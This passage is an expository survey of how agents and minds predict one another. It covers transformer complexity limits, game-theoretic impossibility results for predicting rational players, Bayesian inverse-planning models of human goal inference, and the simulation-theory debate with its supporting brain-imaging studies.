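Language models face a further limit because they are *transformers*, networks that process all the tokens of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The circuits are made of *threshold gates*, which check whether enough of their inputs are on.

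A computer can evaluate such circuits using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists have proved that this is too little memory for PSPACE-complete problems, so no transformer of this kind can decide in a single pass whether a plan exists for STRIPS problems of every size. If a widely believed conjecture is true, the same limit applies even to some problems that ordinary computers solve easily, such as systems of linear equations. Processing at earlier tokens doesn't avoid the limit, because the theorem covers the whole pass over the input.

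The theorem doesn't rule out planning on problems of limited size, or restrict a network with 30 layers to looking 30 steps ahead. Bylander's midpoint idea also works in reverse. One layer can join pairs of adjacent steps into two-step routes, and the next can join those into four-step routes, so the number of steps the network looks ahead can double with each layer if it has room to represent all the routes. Researchers have studied whether training produces such a method by training transformers to search graphs.

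Writing out intermediate steps changes what a transformer can compute. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers generating a polynomial number of intermediate tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. In ordinary predictive training, intermediate steps are available only where the text's author wrote them down, so to predict an unexplained decision, the network has to fit whatever computation it uses into one pass.

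### When the modelled agent predicts the predictor

In all of these cases the modelled agent ignores the predictor. If the agent anticipates the forecast and responds to it, prediction can fail even with unlimited computation. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) constructs such an opponent for any rule that forecasts whether the opponent will choose Left or Right. The opponent chooses Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of at most one half, and Right otherwise. The rule therefore never gives the actual choice a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per round. Always forecasting even odds achieves exactly 1 bit, so no other rule can do better against the opponent built for it.

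This opponent has to know the forecasting rule, and its choices need not be rational. Nachbar's main theorem concerns two rational players in an infinitely repeated game. Each begins with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. The theorem identifies an obstacle to making both players' beliefs open-minded enough that they learn to predict what happens next.

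Nachbar illustrated it with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player expects the other to use one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. A player with these beliefs can learn to predict any of the three. But the best response is to watch the opponent and exploit any regularity, which is not one of the three strategies. If both players respond optimally, each uses a strategy that the other had ruled out. Adding more complicated strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best response becomes more complicated too.

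The general theorem requires the set of expected strategies to be *neutral*. Among other things, the set must not depend on the payoffs, must treat the players and their actions symmetrically, and must include simple variants of the strategies it contains. Nachbar proved that in games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better), sufficiently impatient players can't have beliefs that both make every strategy in the set predictable and make some strategy in the set a best response. For matching pennies and several other games, this holds however patient the players are. The result means the players may fail to learn to predict each other, but Nachbar did not claim that failure is inevitable or even likely. He generalized the result to a larger class of games in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

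A stronger result, which places no restriction on the players' prior beliefs or learning rules, appears in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In it, Foster and Young changed matching pennies so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values the prizes. If A predicts that B will play tails, A's best response is a definite choice. If B predicts that choice, B has a definite response of her own, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomize, and a rational player randomizes only when both actions have exactly equal expected value. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability $q$, this requires

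$$q\,u(H,H) + (1-q)\,u(T,H) = q\,u(H,T) + (1-q)\,u(T,T),$$

where $u(a,b)$ is B's utility when A plays $a$ and B plays $b$. After any given number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, and so only finitely many values of $q$ that B could have reached. Her utilities come from a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero.

That argument covers players who care only about the current round, and the full proof extends it to players who look ahead, with any discount factor below one. The theorem applies to two-person zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability, once the payoffs have been changed slightly at random. It assumes that the players are perfectly rational, that each player's exact payoffs are private, and that they learn about each other only from observed actions. For almost every draw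 of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, even though predicting here means forecasting only the opponent's probabilities, not which side the coin will show. According to the published abstract, forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

Foster and Young stressed that the players are the ones who face this difficulty. An outside observer might still find regularities, such as a long-run frequency of heads close to its equilibrium value. A network that predicts moves in finished chess games is like the outside observer, because the players never responded to its forecasts. A traffic forecaster is more like a player, because drivers consult its forecasts before choosing a route.

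Both impossibility results concern what the players can expect of each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players do learn to predict each other if each initially gives the other's actual strategy some positive probability, however small. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to satisfy when the other player reasons equally well, because a set of strategies broad enough to be interesting tends to leave out the best responses to it.

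A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains how it avoids a version of the liar's paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold, so it can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is consistent with the random answer.

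Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, considered all the environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. A Bayesian agent that plans optimally across this class is also computable with the same oracle. Each agent's beliefs therefore include environments that contain other agents like itself, as Leike explains in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The agents can assign positive probability to one another's strategies even if none of them is simpler than the rest.

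However, all the agents must consult one oracle, whose random answers at the thresholds make their behaviour mutually consistent before play begins. No ordinary program can implement the oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops a version that is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they are correct but can't in general determine when it has finished. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, so the agent and its predictor are the same system.

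## Inverse planning as a model of how people predict one another

Some cognitive scientists think people use inverse planning when they watch one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give the example of a woman who walks down the street, stops, and runs back the way she came. An observer might think she changed her mind about where to go, or that she dropped off a letter and is hurrying to her next errand. In both explanations, she has a goal that makes her movements a sensible plan, but the two can lead to different predictions about where she will go next.

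Baker and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation, a form of offline planning, whose results they could compare with people's judgements.

### The calculation

Suppose an observer sees an agent in a state $s$, such as a position in a maze, and has a list of goals that the agent might have. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give each goal $g$ a prior probability $P(g)$.
2. For each goal, run a planner to find the value $Q_g(s,a)$ of every action $a$ open to the agent. In a maze, this is minus the cost of the best route to the goal that starts with that action.
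3. Convert the values into probabilities with the *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely: $$P(a \mid s,g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_g(s,b)}}.$$
4. When the agent acts, update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule: $$P(g \mid s,a) \propto P(a \mid s,g)\,P(g).$$
5. Predict the next action $a'$ in the new state $s'$ by averaging over the goals: $$P(a' \mid s',s,a) = \sum_g P(a' \mid s',g)\,P(g \mid s,a).$$

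The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When $\beta$ is 0 the agent chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is very large it almost always takes the best action.

The observer uses planning as a subroutine to compute the values $Q_g$. A common method is *value iteration*, which starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly recalculates each one from the values of the states one action away, until the values barely change.

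The observer has to plan separately for each goal, because a square close to one goal may be far from another. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an animated kitchen with a robot and a walking cube of cheese. The cheese wants to reach one of two floor tiles. The robot may want either tile or neither, and it may have any of five attitudes to the cheese, from strongly hindering it to strongly helping it. That makes $2 \times 3 \times 5 = 30$ hypotheses, and the observer needs a separate set of values for each.

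### A walker between two goals

Suppose a walker stands on a line with goal A to her right and goal B to her left, and each step costs 1. A step right shortens the path to A by 1 and lengthens the path to B by 1. If A is $d$ steps away, a route to A that starts with a step right costs $d$. A route that starts with a step left costs $d+2$, because she has to take the step and then undo it. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that a walker who wants A steps right is

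$$\frac{e^{-d}}{e^{-d}+e^{-(d+2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

By the same reasoning, a walker who wants B steps right with probability 0.12. Now suppose the observer thinks both goals are equally likely and sees her take one step right. The probability that she wants A becomes

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88,$$

and the probability that her next step is also to the right is

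$$0.88 \times 0.88 + 0.12 \times 0.12 \approx 0.79.$$

If she steps right again, the observer's log loss is 0.34 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that still gives even odds. The second step raises the observer's probability that she wants A to 0.98 and the probability of another step right to 0.87. The probability of a step right can never exceed 0.88, because the observer expects even a walker who wants A to go the wrong way 12% of the time.

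The observer's predictions depend heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, after seeing a single step to the right, the observer assigns a probability of 0.98 to A and 0.96 to the next step also being to the right. With $\beta = 0.25$, these probabilities are only 0.62 and 0.53, because the observer thinks the walker is so erratic that her movements reveal little.

The planner also makes the prediction depend on the surroundings. Suppose a wall blocks the way left, so the only route to B starts with a step right and loops round behind the wall. A step right is now equally likely under both goals, so the probability of A stays at 0.5. A rule that people want whatever they are moving towards would still favour A.

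In this example the observer computes a plan for reaching A and another for reaching B, then averages over the two plans to get the forecast of 0.79. The observer encodes both goals without pursuing either, because nothing in the calculation scores the observer's own actions by whether the walker arrives.

An observer can use someone else's plan to pursue her own goal. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), participants played a game in which they needed an amulet to reach their treasure but didn't know which wizard had it. Another player did know. At each turn, participants could watch that player take a step for a small penalty or move themselves for a larger one. The paper's model simulated the other player's future moves for each treasure that player might want, weighted the simulations by how likely it judged each goal to be, and estimated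 whether watching would shorten the participant's own search. The number of steps the model spent watching had a correlation of 0.83 with the number people spent. In one game, the other player turned out to be heading for a treasure whose route would reveal nothing useful. People stopped watching after 3.88 steps on average, and the model stopped after 3.

### Mazes and food trucks

Research on infants partly motivated the model. Baker and colleagues cite studies finding that babies between 6 and 12 months old who see a shape take an efficient route to a goal expect it to take an efficient route again when the obstacles change.

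In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 adults watched animations of a dot moving through simple mazes. The instructions described the dot as an alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The best of the models compared allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, with a 25% chance of a change after each move and a $\beta$ of 2.

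Two of the mazes differed only in whether a wall had a gap in it, and the dot took the same path around the wall in both. Participants rated goal B as less likely when there was a gap. Baker and colleagues' explanation was that a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A rule based only on the dot's movements could not produce this difference.

The experiment also included a simple heuristic that used only the dot's latest move. Baker and colleagues built this heuristic as a special case of their changing-goal model, so it still used the planner. Comparing it with the other models therefore did not test planning against no planning.

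Most of this work tested how people infer goals rather than how they predict actions. In the third experiment of the 2009 study, however, participants predicted the dot's future actions. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented an earlier version of the model, which also fitted adults' quantitative predictions.

An agent that can see its whole maze can't have false beliefs about what is in it. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) introduced false beliefs with a story about food trucks. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far parking space, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected to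 find the Mexican truck, although there was no Mexican truck in the scene.

To reach that conclusion, the model has to represent what the student can see, how seeing it changes his beliefs, and what he would plan given those beliefs. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs, and the analysis covered 73 scenarios. In the second, participants knew which food carts the agent preferred and had to work out from his path where three carts stood. The carts could be in six arrangements, and two of them could each be open or closed, which made 24 possible worlds. For each world and each belief the agent might start with, the model computed a *contingent plan*, which specifies what to do after each thing the agent might see.

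Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent knows the true state of the world, and another assumed that walking takes no effort. The third had no planner and used weighted cues from the agent's motion. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
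| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues, no planner | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Predictions based on motion cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model's did, although the cue-based predictions fell mostly into two clusters. They did much worse on the other two tasks. They also required 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, while the full model used the same account of how agents see, believe and plan in both.

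Chandra and colleagues tested inverse planning by using it to influence what people infer. They used an inverse planning model to simulate an audience and searched for animations that would make the model produce a chosen inference, for example that the robot character wants to help the cheese character. In one study, viewers of these animations were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between the two characters correctly than viewers who saw the characters simply follow their best plans.

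### Agents who plan badly

The softmax rule assumes that the agent knows the correct value of every action but sometimes fails to choose the best one. It leaves out the mistakes people make because they didn't think far enough ahead, such as locking themselves out of the house.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, raised a second objection, about the amount of computation required. An observer who has to know the optimal way to reach each goal must solve the whole problem for every goal in advance, which they called "deeply intractable" outside the simplest cases.

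One inverse planning model assumes an agent that stops searching once it has explored a randomly drawn number of states. The agent then carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. Its search is a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that first explores the states with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost remaining.

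To infer such an agent's goal, the observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent acts, the observer increases the weight of the hypotheses that fit and drops some that don't. She extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent has reached the end of that plan or departed from it. The observer still plans for many goals, but only a little at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported high accuracy in many domains, often with orders of magnitude less computation than an earlier method that plans in full.

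Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared this kind of model with human judgements in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. In one of their puzzles, an agent wants a red gem that lies behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its key on the first door without collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at the second. Participants recognized that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew it would never get there. The model with limited planning made the same inference. The standard softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem at that moment and raised the probability of a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

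Across 16 such animations, the limited planner's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 participants. The limited planner did slightly worse than the standard model when the agent had only taken a few false steps. A second experiment added mistaken goals. In it, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer" when it meant "pear", and participants identified the intended word before the agent corrected the spelling.

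These errors are systematic in Kulveit's sense, because anyone who knows how the agent searches can foresee them. Predicting them requires a planner that stops searching where the agent does. An observer who always computed the best plan would wrongly expect the agent to fetch the other keys first.

### When there are too many plans

People's inferences match the full model less closely when an agent has many ways to reach its goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 adults an agent collecting coloured parts to build a product. The agent could choose between several copies of each part, so it could build every product in more than one way. Participants saw part of the agent's path and rated four candidate products.

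A full inverse planning model, which considers every plan for every product, had a correlation of 0.765 with the average ratings. A model that favoured plans easy to predict from the path so far reached 0.916. The full model also tended to do worse when the agent still had more types of part to collect. Across the nine tasks, the number of types remaining had a correlation of −0.71 with the full model's fit and 0.12 with the other model's.

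Nakahashi and Yamada placed the parts so that the two models would favour different products, so the result doesn't show how often full inverse planning fails in ordinary situations. Some participants also matched the full model better. As written, the alternative model still sums over every plan, so it takes no less computation. It captures a bias in people's answers but doesn't explain how they avoid that computation.

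There must be some way to avoid the full calculation, because it can take an enormous amount of computation. Predicting an optimal planner can be as hard as planning even when the goal is known, and uncertainty about the goal adds more computation. If an agent might have any combination of 20 objectives, the observer has more than a million possible goals to plan for. If the observer can assume that the agent has only one or two objectives at a time, that number falls to 210.

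Mark Blokpoel, Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved that inferring goals by inverse planning is intractable in general but tractable under certain restrictions. As with the hardness theorems for planning, the model can still fit people's judgments well in small mazes. In everyday life, either people infer goals in situations that satisfy a suitable restriction, or their answers only approximate the model's. A short list of possible goals would not by itself make inference tractable, because planning for even one of them may be hard.

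Baker and colleagues faced the same problem in the food-truck study. They acknowledged that optimal planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, and they used approximate planners in both experiments.

### Language models in place of the planner

A story, unlike a maze, usually doesn't have a short list of possible actions or a clear measure of the effort each one takes. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to suggest a few things a character might believe or want, and to estimate how probable the character's actions would be in each case. The program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. It starts with as few variables as possible and adds others, such as a goal or an earlier moment in the story, if the answer remains uncertain.

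In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop and wants to make a beautiful bouquet. A monkey damages the roses without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them. AutoToM's first attempt left out what Kavya did and gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were fresh. The program then added her action and her goal, which are evidence that she believed this, because a florist who wanted a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged.

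AutoToM, which uses GPT-4o as its language model, averaged 80.93% on five benchmarks of reasoning about mental states, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o alone. The gain was 31.5 percentage points on MMToM-QA, which asks about long sequences of household activity, but only 4.5 on BigToM, a set of stories.

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) also tested a method on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about 134 videos of people looking for objects in a simulated home. They trained a small language model on similar simulated activity and used it to correct the predictions of a larger one with up to 405 billion parameters. If training had doubled the small model's probability that a person with a certain goal would open the fridge, the method would also double the large model's probability, then rescale all the probabilities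 to add up to 1. The system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier system and 93.0% for people.

Both systems keep the Bayesian part of inverse planning, but instead of running a planner to value each action, they get $P(a \mid s,g)$, or its equivalent when beliefs are involved, directly from a language model. Like the chess networks' playing strength, the benchmark scores don't show whether the language model produces this probability from learned patterns or by latent planning. The scores also come from language models released in 2024, and a newer model might gain less from the added structure.

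### Fitting judgements without running a planner

Cognitive scientists distinguish between a *computational-level* theory, which describes what function the mind computes and why, and an *algorithmic-level* theory, which describes the steps it uses to compute it. Baker and colleagues placed the food-truck model at the computational level. Their program evaluates all combinations of beliefs and desires at once, but they noted that people could reach similar answers by inferring the desires first and then returning to the beliefs.

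People could also reach similar answers without a planner. Someone who had watched enough people walk along the line could learn that a person who has taken one step right takes another 79% of the time, and that this rises to 87% after two steps. Her predictions would be identical to the model's, and she wouldn't need to represent either goal.

The 73 scenarios in the food-truck experiment fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far space and coming back. The model's predictions of desire, averaged within each type, correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the predictions for individual scenarios had no reliable correlation with the ratings (0.07). A table with one row for each type could therefore reproduce the desire ratings about as well as the planner did. The belief ratings are better evidence that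 people consider the details of a route, because they changed with the layout even within a type, and the model partly predicted those changes (a correlation of 0.28).

Averaging across participants can also make a model look closer to how individuals think. In Nakahashi and Yamada's experiment, the full model had a correlation of 0.765 with the averaged ratings, but an average correlation of 0.513 with individual participants' ratings. Some of that difference arises because averaging removes noise. But averaging can also combine people who use different methods, so the result may match a model that few of them follow.

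The maze with the gap is harder to explain without planning. Participants had to notice a route that the dot didn't take and judge whether it would have been shorter, which they could not do from a memory of typical movements. But they could see the whole maze from above, and an adult used to walls and doorways may see at a glance which way is shorter, without tracing the route. Like amortized planning in a network, this shortcut would give the same judgements as running a planner. Telling the two apart therefore requires evidence about the process itself, such as whether predicting a choice uses the same brain activity as making one.

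## Whether people predict others by running their own decision-making

People may predict others' decisions using the same mechanism they use to make their own. According to *simulation theory*, an observer imagines having the other person's beliefs and desires, runs her own decision-making on them, and expects the other person to make the resulting decision. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed versions of the theory in separate papers in 1986. Alvin Goldman developed another in 1989 and extended it in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006). The inverse planning model describes a calculation that fits many of people's judgements, and simulation theory adds a claim about which part of the mind performs it.

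### Taking a planner offline

The clearest account of the mechanism comes from two critics, Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*. In their simplified picture, a person's beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making system, which sends its decisions to the mechanisms that control her movements. To simulate someone else, she has to disconnect this system at both ends. Suppose Ann wants to predict what her neighbour Ben would do if he thought there was a burglar in his basement (the burglar is Gordon's example):

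1. Ann sets aside her own belief that the basement is empty. She gives her decision-making system the pretended belief that a burglar is there, along with Ben's desires, such as keeping his children safe.
2. The system treats these inputs as it would treat her own. It works out what would follow from going downstairs or calling the police.
3. It settles on calling the police.
4. This decision doesn't reach the mechanisms that control Ann's movements. She doesn't pick up the phone, but she expects Ben to.

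Ann predicts Ben's decision by running her own planner offline, with the same computation she uses to decide for herself. If she fails to replace all the relevant beliefs and desires of her own with Ben's, she predicts what she would do instead of what he would do. If she then fails to keep the resulting decision offline, she acts on it herself, for example by calling the police about a burglar she only imagined.

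Gordon supported the theory with reports from chess players, who say they picture the board from the other side, treat the opposing pieces as their own and decide what to play. Stich and Nichols replied that such reports reveal little about the mechanism. They argued that people who count the windows in their house from memory often imagine walking through the rooms, but must be drawing on stored knowledge of the house.

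### Predicting from a theory of minds

The rival view, *theory-theory*, is that people predict each other using stored information about how minds work. Stich and Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how a new plane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from an aerodynamics textbook, or she can put a model of the plane in a wind tunnel and watch what happens.

They used "theory" broadly. The information could be stored as rules or as connection strengths in a neural network, and people could use it without being aware of it. By this definition, the weights of a chess network such as Maia would count as a theory of human players.

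The two sides disagree about whether people use the same system for deciding and predicting, which is a different question from whether they plan when they predict. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out to Stich and Nichols that a person's own decision-making might rely on a stored theory of decisions. Stich and Nichols therefore classed a prediction as simulation only if it used the system that makes the observer's own decisions. Under this definition, if Ann had a second planner that she used only for predicting other people, it would count as part of her theory of minds, even though it planned.

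Daniel Dennett objected that simulation turns out to be a kind of theorizing. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can predict what the bridge will do only by knowing some engineering. Goldman replied that a process, rather than a theory, can drive the simulation of a person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*. Ann has no internal system that works like a bridge, but she does have a decision-making system. If Ben's works similarly, she can use hers to predict his decisions without knowing how either works.

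Gordon also argued that simulation is the simpler hypothesis, because the mind needs a decision-making system anyway. Stich and Nichols agreed that it does, but said that simulation would require extra machinery to supply the pretended inputs and treat the output as a prediction about someone else. The mind already has machinery for applying stored theories, since people can't predict how objects fall by running their own decision-making.

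Gordon's point also doesn't apply to a network trained only to predict text. Such a network has no history of making decisions, so it has no existing planner to reuse. It would develop one during training only if planning improved its predictions.

### The argument from error

If people predict others' decisions by running their own decision-making, they should correctly predict even quirks they can't explain, just as a model plane in a wind tunnel reproduces effects the engineer has never heard of. Stich and Nichols argued that people often fail to predict such quirks, using examples from a 1980 book by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross.

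In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of several identical garments and strongly preferred the ones furthest to the right. Most people who hear about the set-up expect random choices. In another experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and the seller later tried to buy the tickets back. Workers who had been assigned a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. When Stich described this experiment to large undergraduate classes, almost nobody predicted the difference.

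The psychologist Rebecca Saxe argued that the direction of people's errors also matters. In *Against simulation* (2005), she compared predicting a person to predicting where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral water slide. Someone who tests a small model of the slide will make errors scattered around the right answer. But many people draw a path that keeps curving after the tube leaves the slide, because they hold a false theory of motion.

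Saxe found the same kind of one-sided error in predictions about minds. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, spouses rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. They tended to claim as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good, but each expected the other to claim more of the good events and fewer of the bad. Their predictions matched the popular belief that people are self-serving, not the way they had just answered themselves.

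Supporters of simulation theory reply that even a good simulator gives wrong answers when it gets the wrong inputs. A student who imagines choosing a lottery ticket may not imagine the attachment that comes with really choosing one. This reply explains some errors well. For example, people tend to assume that others know what they know, which is what would happen if they simulated others without setting aside their own beliefs.

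Saxe answered that the reply has to explain why the inputs are wrong in a particular way. In her best example, a four-year-old and an adult watched a hidden bead move from a dish of red and green beads into a bag, and only the child knew it was green. Most of the children said red when asked what colour the adult thought it was. A child who simulated the adult's ignorance would say that the adult didn't know, and one who mistakenly used her own knowledge in the simulation would say green. Saxe argued that the children applied a mistaken rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

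*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds to errors of this kind in both adults and children. Saxe herself allowed for a hybrid, in which people use beliefs about minds to set up a simulation and adjust it. This hybrid can explain the errors, but it requires people to have some theory of minds, and simulation theory was originally attractive because it required none.

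### What Heal thought people must share

Heal argued more narrowly that simulation is necessary only for predicting thoughts that follow from the content of other thoughts. To predict what a mathematician will conclude from some premises, an observer has to work out what follows from them. People can think about any subject, so a theory that listed their conclusions would have to cover every subject. An observer who can already reason about the subject doesn't need the list. This argument resembles the point that a lookup table for conversation would be impossibly large. It also gives a reason to expect that a good predictor of reasoning can do some of that reasoning itself.

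The garment experiment doesn't count against this version, because nobody reasons from "this one is on the right" to "this one is better made". In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols accepted part of Heal's position and disputed the rest.

An experiment they had described in 1992 is harder for Heal to dismiss. Two children saw that a box held only one kind of sweet, and then heard that one sweet had been moved from the box to a bag. Four-year-olds worked out what was in the bag, but most of them denied that the other child knew, although that child had the same information. They could make the inference but apparently didn't use this ability to predict that the other child would make it too. Children may therefore have to learn to use their own reasoning to predict other people's, or people may do this only for some questions.

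In 2003 Nichols and Stich partly changed their minds about simulation. They noted that people predict one another's everyday inferences well but biased decisions badly, and proposed starting from a strong presumption that the accurate predictions come from simulation. Saxe disagreed because a simplified theory of minds would also be right most of the time, so accuracy alone can't show whether people are simulating.

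### Changing the observer's own decisions

A more direct test is to bias people's own decision-making and see whether their predictions shift with it. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) did this in *Deciding to simulate*, using choices between a small guaranteed payoff and a gamble for a larger one. One group first faced mostly gambles with a high chance of winning, and the other faced mostly gambles with a low chance. Both groups then saw the same balanced set. People used to good gambles should find middling ones less attractive.

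When participants kept choosing for themselves, the difference between the groups was weak and faded over time. It was clearer among 266 people who predicted an average person's choices. Those used to good gambles predicted that the person would gamble less. Another 199 people predicted the choices of two imaginary characters, one cautious and one risk-loving. The earlier gambles affected their predictions for the cautious character but had no detectable effect on their predictions for the risk-loving one. How often participants had gambled themselves was also related to their predictions for the average person and the cautious character, but not for the risk-loving one.

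Stuchlý and colleagues concluded that people use their own decision-making to predict some people and not others. The evidence that people sometimes don't use it is weaker. In their statistical model, the estimated shift in how participants valued risk for the risk-loving character could be between −0.34 and 0.33. That range includes shifts as large as the likely one for the cautious character (0.09 to 0.50).

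They also suggested that the earlier gambles might have changed how participants perceived the numbers. If so, someone who predicted from a theory could have shown the same bias, because she would have applied her theory to a chance of winning that already looked worse to her.

### Brain activity during choice and prediction

Neuroscientists first connected simulation theory with *mirror neurons*, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Saxe doubted that these cells could represent beliefs, and proposed testing whether they fire when a person reaches for an empty spot because he wrongly believes an apple is there. Shaun Gallagher argued in *Simulation trouble* that this mirroring lacks the pretence that simulation theory requires. Later studies looked for the values people assign to options, which bear more directly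 on decisions.

Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, asked people to choose between a small payment soon and a larger one later. After screening 87 people, they paired ten who would readily wait for more money with ten who preferred less money sooner. Participants learned their partner's preferences by trial and error. Then, in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, they chose for themselves in some blocks of trials and as their partner would have in others.

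For each person in a pair, Nicolle and colleagues calculated how much more the preferred option was worth than the other. These value differences varied almost independently because the partners had very different preferences, so the researchers could look for both in the same brain activity. They analysed data from 19 participants.

| Participant chooses for | Lower region (ventromedial prefrontal cortex) | Upper region (dorsomedial prefrontal cortex) |
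|---|---|---|
| Herself | Her own values | Her partner's values |
| Her partner | Her partner's values | Her own values |

Both regions lie along the middle of the front of the brain. The lower one tracked the values behind the choice the participant was making, and the upper one tracked the values of the person she was not choosing for. When she switched whom she was choosing for, the regions swapped whose values they tracked, so they were not each devoted to one person.

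The result supports only a weaker version of the idea that one decision-making system chooses a person's own actions and, with its output disconnected, predicts other people's. The system that guided a participant's actions could use someone else's preferences as well as her own. But the values she didn't act on appeared in a neighbouring region, which might do the same kind of calculation separately.

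A replication attempt gave mixed results. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (2019) used almost the same task with 20 people. An analysis that entered the difference between the two options as a single variable found no sign of the values that participants were not acting on. Repeating Nicolle and colleagues' analysis, which entered the two options separately, did reveal such a signal in the upper region, but it was about 3 centimetres further back than theirs, close to an area they had distinguished from their own. The study also found a pattern of activity for value in the upper region that generalized between choices for oneself and choices for another person, which is good evidence of a shared code but not of the swap.

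### Learning what someone else will choose

The participants in those studies had learned their partner's preferences beforehand. *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions* (Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2012) examined how people learn to predict someone else's choices. In one task, 36 people repeatedly chose between two symbols and learned from the results how likely each was to pay. In the other, they predicted another player's choices in the first task. They believed the player was an earlier participant, but a computer program generated the choices.

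In the second task, an observer could learn from two kinds of error. Suppose the other player picks a symbol and it pays. If the observer thought he gave it a 60% chance of paying, the error in the expected reward is 0.4. If she thought there was a 30% chance that he would pick it, the error in her prediction of his action is 0.7. A model that learned from both errors fitted people's predictions better than models that used only one.

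Most participants were cautious when playing for themselves, but their predictions matched a program that was indifferent to risk, so they were not simply predicting their own choices. In a separate experiment, people's predictions also matched a cautious program.

The reward error in predicting the other player appeared in the same lower region as the reward error from participants' own choices. The action error appeared in the upper region and in an area towards the side of the frontal lobe. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that people simulate someone else with their own valuation process, and correct the simulation by watching what that person does. This account is close to the hybrid Saxe described.

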